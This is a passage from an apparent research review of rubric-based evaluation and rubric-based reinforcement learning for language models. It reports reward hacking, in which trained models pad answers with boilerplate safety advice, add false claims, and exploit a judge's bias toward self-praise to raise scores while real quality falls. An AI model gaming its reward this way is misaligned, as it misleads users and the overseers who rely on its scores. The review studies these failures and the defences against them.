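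The wording of a criterion also partly predicts the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained a small model to predict judges' verdicts from the rubric text alone, and it did better than chance on HealthBench and another benchmark. The paper attributes this to variable and ambiguous wording, but the same result could arise because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Anyone can guess, without reading the answers or the judge's reasons, that more answers will "recommend seeing a doctor" than will "advise raising the hips".

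### One model's rubric in another model's hands

If a criterion's meaning depends on the model that wrote it, a rubric may work well when that model is the judge and badly when another model is. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, tested this with a procedure called GER-Eval. They used five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) and four collections of texts with human ratings. Each model wrote criteria for each collection, usually five to seven at a time, under three conditions: from a task description alone, with sample inputs added, and with good and bad outputs added as well. It then scored texts with its own criteria. The criteria are broad qualities rated on a scale, such as coherence or depth, unlike the prompt-specific, yes-or-no criteria in most of the work described so far.

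To test transfer, Siro and colleagues had other models apply the rubrics that GPT-4o and Llama had written to the same texts. The texts came from two collections, USR (replies in everyday conversation) and SumPubMed (summaries of biomedical papers). The table averages the results over the criteria in each rubric. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts rather than between the judges. Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two judges and counts only exact matches as agreement.

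| Texts | Author of the rubric | Intraclass correlation (range) | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Llama | 0.77 (0.73 to 0.81) | 0.37 |
| Conversation | GPT-4o | 0.60 (0.40 to 0.78) | 0.46 |
| Biomedical summaries | Llama | 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.19) | −0.03 |
| Biomedical summaries | GPT-4o | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.19) | 0.00 |

The rubrics transferred fairly well for conversation but not at all for biomedical summaries, where judges barely agreed even on "coherence" and "relevance". Among GPT-4o's criteria for conversation, judges agreed most on depth and least on creativity and humor. Which model wrote the more reliable rubric for conversation depends on the measure, since Llama's led to more consistent rankings of the replies, while GPT-4o's led judges to give identical scores more often.

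Siro and colleagues conclude that each model has its own "evaluation dialect" and understands its own rubrics best, human ones less well, and other models' least. Their evidence for this order is weak. They measured a model's consistency by having it score the same texts with and without worked examples in the prompt. Averaged over all five models and four collections, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.71 when a model used its own rubric and 0.76 when it used the human one, so by this measure the models were no more consistent with their own rubrics.

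The biomedical results may also have little to do with who wrote the criteria. Even with the human-written rubric, the models' scores for those summaries barely correlated with the experts' (−0.09 to 0.30, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for conversation). Models that can't tell a good biomedical summary from a bad one will disagree whatever rubric they use. The summaries may also have nearly all received similar scores. With its own rubric, GPT-4o gave the same score with and without examples 92% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.53, as would happen if nearly all the summaries got the same score. If so, the intraclass correlation can be near zero even when the judges' scores are close.

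These models are from 2024, and more specific criteria probably transfer better. For example, the learned bank in *Support Vector Rubrics* kept most of its accuracy with four judges that were not used in its training.

### Criteria as test items

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, choose criteria for comparing AI systems with item response theory, the theory of examinations that Yazdani and colleagues apply to individual responses. In their version, a system of ability θ passes a criterion of difficulty b and discrimination a with probability

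$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},\qquad I(\theta)=a^2P(1-P)$$

where I is the criterion's information about systems of that ability. Information adds up across criteria, and the standard error of an estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total. Suppose two criteria both have a discrimination of 2, and the systems under comparison have abilities near 0:

| Criterion | Difficulty | Chance of passing | Information | Standard error with 25 such criteria |
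|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops follow a sensible order | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| Route avoids stairs | −3 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 2.0 |

Judges will agree on almost every verdict for the criterion about stairs, because almost every plan passes it. But it would take about 100 such criteria to provide as much information as one about the order of stops. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1, an error of 2.0 makes an ability estimate useless.

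Mengting Chen and colleagues' selection method adds one criterion at a time and gives less credit for information about abilities that earlier choices already cover, so it tends to pick criteria of different difficulties. On one set of financial tasks, 49 criteria chosen this way were enough to reach a target correlation with the full pool's ranking of the systems, compared with 131 without the method. Because the full pool's ranking comes from generated criteria rather than experts, a bias in the pool would carry over to the smaller set. The method also can't add a requirement that the generator missed, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

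The theory assumes that a single quality underlies the verdicts and that the verdicts are independent once that quality is known. Duplicate criteria violate the second assumption. With only about ten systems to compare, estimates of each criterion's discrimination are poor, so Mengting Chen and colleagues limit how far the estimates can vary and require them to be positive. They also describe a rule that removes criteria on which better systems do worse, but those criteria would need negative estimates, which the method doesn't allow, so the rule seems to have nothing to remove. The criterion requiring at least eight stops would get a low weight instead of being removed.

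### What a demand for unanimity discards

A simple way to get reliable criteria is to keep only those on which all judges agree. Luan and colleagues had models read ten reports on each of 104 financial questions and propose criteria. Of the 14,450 criteria proposed, they kept the 3,687 (25.5%) on which all three judges agreed for every one of the ten reports.

More than a quarter of the criteria that passed a strict test of reliability, 1,087 in all, produced the same verdict for all ten reports. The verdict was "yes" for 1,056 of these, which were too easy to separate the reports, and "no" for the other 31. Removing all 1,087 left the order of the ten systems unchanged but widened the gap between the best and worst pass rates from 25.6 to 36.4 percentage points.

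The criteria that failed the unanimity test are a greater loss, because many of them may have been good. If each of K judges makes independent errors at a rate ε, the chance that they all agree about M reports is

$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)^K+\varepsilon^K\big]^M$$

If three judges each make errors 5% of the time, only 21% of criteria will pass a filter that requires them to agree on all ten reports, even if every criterion is equally clear. With 20 reports, fewer than 5% will pass. On the items that the analysts also graded, the model judges were unanimous 84.8% of the time. If their disagreements had been spread evenly across criteria, 19% of the criteria would have passed with ten reports. The actual figure was only moderately higher, at 25.5%, which suggests that the filter discarded many criteria because of occasional judge errors rather than real ambiguity.

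Mengting Chen and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *FinResearchBench II*, derived this formula and argue that requiring unanimity removes informative and uninformative criteria at the same rate. This follows from their assumption that judges err equally often on everything. In practice, judges probably disagree more about borderline cases, which are more common when a criterion sorts good responses from very good ones. Requiring unanimity would then favor easy criteria. If judges disagree about the pace of two tours out of ten, the filter removes the pace criterion even if it correctly sorts the other eight, but it keeps the criterion about stairs because every tour avoids them.

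The filter may also tilt the rubric toward criteria that are easiest to verify. When Luan and colleagues had one model grade reports three times, its verdict changed at least once for 10.0% of checks on insight and 6.9% of checks on following instructions. If a criterion had to keep the same verdict across repeated gradings on each of ten reports, and the changes were independent, 35% of insight criteria and 49% of instruction-following criteria would pass.

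Mengting Chen and colleagues replace unanimity with an estimate of how often judges agree on a criterion:

$$\hat q=\frac{1+n_{\text{agree}}}{2+n_{\text{total}}}$$

A criterion on which all the judges agree for nine reports out of ten gets an estimate of 10/12, or 0.83, and one on which they agree for all ten gets 0.92. Both pass a threshold of 0.8. On JudgmentBench, filtering by this estimate raised agreement with human verdicts from a kappa of 0.60 to 0.74. Any filter that removes the criteria that are hardest to judge should produce some of that gain, so the gain doesn't show that the remaining criteria cover what matters. The estimate is also high for criteria on which all the judges make the same errors, since it counts agreement without checking whether the verdicts are right.

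*From Structure to Validity* (2026) distinguishes agreement between judges from the usefulness of a criterion. When its method splits a criterion into narrower ones, it separately measures how closely judges agree, how much the scores vary across responses, and how similar the new criteria's scoring patterns are. The variation in scores doesn't show whether the responses are ranked correctly.

*PReMISE* (2026) audits rubrics for their structure, reliability, fit with known preferences, and resistance to responses designed to fool the judge. No source of rubrics came first on all four, and six methods led on at least one. Close agreement between judges did not guarantee that a rubric was hard to exploit. For example, every judge will pass a useless response on the criterion "has three headings" if it has three headings. Refining the rubrics reduced the rate at which responses fooled the judge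 from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.52 on a scale similar to kappa's.

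## What happens when a model is trained against a fixed rubric

Tests on preference pairs measure how well a rubric ranks existing responses, but training changes the responses. For example, a rubric for walking tour plans might reward mentioning public toilets. Before training, a plan that mentions them may well be better than one that doesn't, because it probably considers walkers' other needs too. A model trained to mention toilets will do so in good and bad plans alike, so the mention will no longer indicate that a plan considers those other needs. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises without a matching rise in quality.

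A fixed rubric can fail in this way because it lacks a requirement, so that a walking tour that doubles back loses no points. The judge can also be fooled, for example by a response that claims to avoid stairs but sends the walkers up a castle tower. Or a criterion may be too easy to meet without substance, as when "take breaks as needed" satisfies "mentions rest breaks". A perfect judge would catch the false claim about stairs, but it would still have to accept the empty advice about breaks, and it couldn't penalize doubling back without a criterion that covers it.

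### Separating the judge's errors from the rubric's

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI released in May 2026, measures the judge's errors separately from the rubric's. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Language models wrote the training rubrics, which came from RubricHub. The researchers used HealthBench's physician-written rubrics only for testing.

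A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses on the same criteria. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to pass and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel (%) | New passes that the panel rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
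| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | rose from 39 to 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | rose from 63 to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 15 to 21 throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 19 to 28 throughout |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had leveled off. A policy that has stopped improving produces few real gains, so the share of rejected passes would rise somewhat even if the judge made no more errors than before. But the medical model trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, compared with 0.316 at step 450 with the stronger judge.

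The judges made three kinds of errors, in roughly equal numbers. They passed criteria with several parts when the response met only some of the parts, gave credit for things the response only implied, and accepted a related claim in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

In a controlled experiment reported in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave the judge a known bias. They added 0.5 to the score of any response with a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and trained Qwen3-4B on the resulting scores. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. Training raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. Exploitation began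 between steps 68 and 478, and tended to begin sooner when good answers already had the rewarded feature early in training.

### When the rubric prefers the worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the original model with the medical model trained with the stronger judge. When using the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale of 1 to 7, training raised completeness from 4.6 to 5.6 but lowered factual correctness from 4.9 to 4.0, conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8, and overall quality from 4.9 to 3.9.

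The instructions may have contributed to this reversal. They told the rubric-free judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the same instructions and found that a model trained in the usual way on RubricHub's medical rubrics beat the original model only 10.6% of the time.

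The pattern also depends on the subject and is clearest in medicine. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of medical comparisons. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model, and in science they disagreed.

### Presence-based and absence-based criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is the kind of criteria rubrics contain. A presence-based criterion rewards a response for containing something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor. An absence-based criterion rewards it for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented detail. Presence-based criteria are easier to write, because a rubric can list the facts an answer should include but not every way it could mislead.

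A language model classified 12,956 criteria from 500 RubricHub prompts. Presence-based criteria made up 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. These are shares of weight, though Ryu and colleagues cite them as shares of the number of criteria. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

The table shows how often the medical model met RubricHub's criteria before and after training with the stronger judge:

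| What the criterion checks | Share of weight (%) | Met before (%) | Met after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| A list of items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Style and communication | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| Safety advice | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| **All presence-based** | 90.2 | 27.6 | 42.5 |
| Factual correctness | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
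| Avoidance of specified content | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| **All absence-based** | 8.6 | 51.6 | 49.6 |

Safety advice, which a model can often supply with a stock sentence, improved the most. At these weights, gains on presence-based criteria raised the total score by about 13 points, while losses on absence-based criteria lowered it by only 0.2.

Over the same training run, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and came to contain more factual claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues followed each prompt through training and found that meeting more presence-based criteria correlated with length (0.53), the number of claims (0.44) and the number of false claims (0.20), but hardly at all with the share of claims that were false (−0.01). The extra errors therefore seem to come mainly from writing more. Meeting absence-based criteria had no correlation with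 length.

The paper stresses that these results are correlational and don't establish that the mix of criteria caused the decline in quality. Testing that would require training again with a different mix. Each configuration was also run only once.

### Gaining points with boilerplate

Suppose the walking tour rubric has four presence-based criteria and two absence-based ones, which require the route to avoid stairs and the response to contain no false statements. The original answer gives only a good step-free route. A padded version adds: "Take breaks as needed, carry water, and consult your doctor before a long walk. Public toilets are available at every stop." The claim about toilets is false.

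| Criterion | Weight | Original | Padded | Padded, with stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids stairs | 5 | pass | pass | fail |
| Mentions rest breaks | 3 | fail | pass | pass |
| Advises consulting a doctor | 2 | fail | pass | pass |
| Mentions public toilets | 1 | fail | pass | pass |
| Advises carrying water | 1 | fail | pass | pass |
| Contains no false statements | 1 | pass | fail | fail |
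| **Score** | 13 | 6/13 | 12/13 | 7/13 |

The padding doubles the score, although it gives the walkers little help and could mislead them. If one response in a GRPO group of eight contains the padding and the other seven match the original, the padded response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. Rearranging the stops to avoid doubling back would improve the tour but would not raise its score. A padded tour that sends elderly walkers up stairs still scores higher than the original.

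*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured similar incentives by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed the reward by about 1 point.

The paper attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria, because a sum lets easy points make up for a serious failure. It tests this by comparing versions of Qwen3-4B trained with the same criteria combined in different ways. In the table, coverage is the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear rather than buried in text.

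| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Credit only if every criterion in a group passes | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Requiring groups of criteria to pass together recovered about a third of the appropriateness lost in training, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. Adding up scores for individual criteria is therefore part of the problem, but every trained model still scored far below the original model on appropriateness.

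### Hiding some of the criteria

In *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026), Minglai Yang and colleagues keep the rubric fixed but hide a random 30% or 50% of its criteria at each training step. They score all the responses in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the scores are comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns points only some of the time, while a response that is better in many ways should score well on whichever criteria remain.

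They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the results on HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. The table gives average scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600:

| Model | Medicine: none hidden | 30% | 50% | Science: none hidden | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
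| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak. In science, the 8B model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. Peak scores were usually similar with and without dropout. In medicine, the 8B run without dropout peaked at 31.2, above the late average of either dropout run, so stopping it at its peak would have worked at least as well as dropout.

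Finding that moment normally requires an expensive judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. In all four of their main runs, this drop was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

The medical gains from dropout may be partly chance. A second run of the 4B model with half the criteria hidden scored 23.1, about the same as without dropout. Hiding 60% of the criteria made the 8B model slightly worse than hiding none. But in an independent test, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026, *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*) trained Qwen3-4B with a different judge, and dropout improved scores late in training on all four benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 points.

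Dropout can weaken the incentive to exploit one badly worded criterion or one mistake by the judge. It works less well when several criteria reward the same trick. If two near-duplicate criteria each have an independent 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried hiding similar criteria together, which usually helped a little more.

Padding that satisfies several unrelated criteria is harder to stop with dropout. There are 20 ways to hide three of the six criteria in the walking-tour rubric, and the padded tour beats the original in 18 of them and ties in the other two. Dropout also can't add a missing requirement or correct a judge that makes the same mistake on every criterion. Even with half the criteria hidden, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 37% of the medical criteria, judging by Claude's verdicts, compared with 40% without dropout.

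### Checking that the credited content is there

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) focuses on judges giving credit for content that a response doesn't contain. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The judge passes the response even though it says only that guidelines differ by region.

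One test measured how often graders give credit for content that is missing. GPT-5.5 deleted the required content from 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Human-written rubrics don't prevent the problem. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, the reward rose while the scores from three stronger judges fell.

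MetaRubric has the judge give each criterion three scores from 0 to 1: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three:

$$\rho_k=\min\left(u_k^{\text{sat}},\,u_k^{\text{cov}},\,u_k^{\text{sup}}\right)$$

The method also caps the total reward if the response makes unsupported claims, and multiplies the reward by (1 + Q)/2, where Q is the response's lowest score among relevance, coherence and concision. Suppose the padded tour gets a credit of 0.2 for rest breaks and a Q of 0.4, with everything else unchanged. Its score falls from 0.92 to 0.52, still slightly above the original's 0.46. The cap for unsupported claims could lower it further.

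After each stage of training, MetaRubric gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often. It also uses the policy's responses to find and revise ambiguous wording. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". MetaRubric adopts a revision only if it brings the judge's verdicts on other responses closer to reference verdicts and a separate review finds that it keeps the original meaning.

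Qwen3-4B trained with MetaRubric reached 78.4% accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, compared with 72.4% with ordinary GRPO. On HealthBench-Hard's accuracy criteria, the score rose from 10.6 to 13.0. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 76.6% and 13.3 without MetaRubric's changes. Removing MetaRubric's evidence checks lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by 1.2 points, and freezing the criteria and weights lowered it by 3.2. Each result comes from a single training run.

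When Fan and Yoon retrained the model from the start with the final revised rubric held fixed, it scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, below the 10.6 from ordinary training. They suggest that the revisions help because each one matches the model's errors at that stage of training.

MetaRubric targets both judges that credit missing content and criteria loose enough to allow it. Its success still depends on the judge, because GPT-5.4-mini gives all three scores and supplies the reference verdicts for revisions. Fan and Yoon ran the deletion test only with the ordinary grading instructions. The design lets revisions clarify requirements but not add them, so a rubric that doesn't cover doubling back still won't after revision.

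### Supplying what the rubric leaves out

*RubricArmor* (October 2026) looks for missing requirements before training begins. Much like Rubricon's negative probing, it has one model write seriously flawed responses that still pass every criterion. A second model confirms each flaw, and a third revises the rubric until the response fails. In one example, the original rubric checks only that the response names Paris as the capital of France, so a response that also places Paris in Asia passes. These repairs raised average pair accuracy on nine test sets from 70.1% to 77.1%, and the resulting rubrics produced the best trained model in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method can repair only defects that the first model finds, whereas adding criteria during training can respond to new ones.

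Ryu and colleagues instead add a general penalty for padding and errors. Their reward, FORK, divides a response into units of about one sentence and calculates precision, the share of units that are both true and necessary. It combines this with the usual rubric score, here called recall:

$$r=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\beta^2\,\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall, but a response still can't get a high reward if either precision or recall is very low. On the medical prompts, the trained model's win rate against the original model was 10.6% with the usual reward and 68.0% with FORK. The responses from the FORK-trained model met about as many criteria and were much shorter.

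FORK can penalize false claims that no criterion mentions, but it counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion. In the padded tour, "Carry water" would therefore probably still count as necessary, while a sentence explaining how to visit the stops without doubling back would count as padding.
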